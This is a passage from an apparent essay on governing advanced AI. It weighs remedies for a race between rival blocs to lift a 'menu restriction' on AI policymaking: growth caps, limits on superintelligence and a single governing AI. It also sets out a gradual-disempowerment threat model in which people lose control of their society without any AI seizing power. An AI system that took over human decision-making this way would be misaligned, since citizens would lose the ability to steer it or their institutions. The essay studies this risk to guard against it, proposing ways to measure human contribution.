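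The leader could use its extra time to find an adequate policy. Suppose its citizens submit 100 proposals a week and one in 1,000 would be adequate. If the leader can wait a year, it will collect 5,200 proposals, with a 99% chance that at least one is adequate. But if everyone's technology advances ten times faster, a rival that was a year behind will be only about five weeks behind. In five weeks the leader would collect 500 proposals, and the chance would fall to 39%. A lead therefore gives people the least time to think when change is fastest, which is when they are most likely to need it.

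Other countries would also have to trust the leader. They would have no guarantee that it would wait, and could reasonably fear that it would use its lead to control them.

### A limit on the speed of change

Finnveden also suggests limiting the speed of change directly. Under the heading "Never go faster than X?", he proposes capping technological and economic growth at perhaps five times the 2023 rate. World output grew by roughly 3% that year, so the cap would be about 15% a year, enough to double output every five years.

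This proposal addresses the cause of the race, because the blocs have less reason to drop the restriction if the gap opens more slowly. A three-year legislative process would span 15 years' worth of change, instead of 30 at ten times the present pace. In the game, where *A* and *S* rose by 0.5 a year at today's pace, the race would begin after more than 14 months instead of seven. The limit would prevent the race entirely only if people could write adequate proposals as fast as the gap opened.

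A limit on growth would delay good things along with bad ones. People who would have received a new cancer drug next year might have to wait another year. Economic output is also a poor measure of danger, since an engineered virus could kill millions without first increasing output. And each bloc would be tempted to break the limit for the same reasons it was tempted to drop the menu restriction, so the limit would need inspectors too.

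In its November statement, OpenAI proposed a different limit, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limit could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. Amodei has also said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, and to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

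Such a limit could help by slowing the discoveries that make menus obsolete and by keeping an unrestricted AI from being much better at policy than people are. However, warnings about what AI could do may also encourage people to race. Finnveden acknowledges that a persuasive case for explosive growth could lead some people to do so.

### If one AI governed everyone

If a single AI governed both blocs under one menu restriction, neither bloc could fall behind the other, so *S* would disappear and people could decide whether to keep the restriction on its merits. With *A* at 4 and *R* at 3, each bloc would gain 1 by lifting the restriction, because it would face the risk from one unrestricted AI instead of two. Lifting the restriction could therefore be reasonable in a world with a single AI, even though it leaves everyone worse off in a race.

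This conclusion depends on people estimating *R* correctly, which would be harder without rivals. Italy could learn from Wuhan's lockdown because the two places had different governments. If one AI made the same mistake everywhere, people would have no better-governed country to compare their own with or escape to.

Competition could also continue inside the state. A party might promise voters that it would free the AI to cure more diseases, and a ministry might ask for an exemption because another ministry already had one. Countries might also race to make their own AI the only one. Parekh (2026), in a commentary in *AI* on the idea of letting one or two AIs run things, prefers billions of AI systems working for eight billion people. That would avoid a single point of failure but bring back competition between the people those systems served.

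### Losing control while the rule stays in force

All these remedies assume that somebody decides to drop the restriction. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody makes that decision and no AI tries to seize power. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need people as workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and those that still rely on people lose out to competitors that don't. Each replacement may be sensible in itself, but together they could leave people unable to influence their society, perhaps permanently.

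A state could go through this process with its menu restriction fully in force. Its ministries would start using AI to draft proposals because other countries' ministries did. They would write broader entries to save time, and parliament would accept more of the AI's suggestions because its members could no longer keep up. If the state raised most of its revenue from AI companies, it would also have less reason to care whether citizens proposed anything. Eventually people would choose hardly any of the content of the proposals, even though every proposal would still have a person's name on it.

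Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have modelled how AI could erode people's ability to shape the future over time. One of them, Benjamin Boudreaux, worries that there may be no dramatic moment when people notice the loss, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

Losing relative power does not always make people worse off. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many still lived comfortably, and most other people eventually benefited. If AI made everyone much richer, people might likewise live better despite having less control over society. The comparison is limited, because aristocrats kept legal rights and owned property in a society that other humans ran. Another objection is that power is more likely to pass to a few people who control AI than to leave human control altogether. That would also defeat the purpose of the menu restriction,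 since those few could write all the proposals.

An agreement between blocs could address this danger by measuring how much people contribute to the menu. Inspectors could count how many adopted policies began as an AI's suggestion, and how often parliament rejected or substantially changed such a suggestion. A state could also have people write the whole menu for a few subjects each year without AI, then compare it with the usual menu. If the human proposals got worse every year, people would be losing the ability that the restriction depends on, even though the law had not changed.
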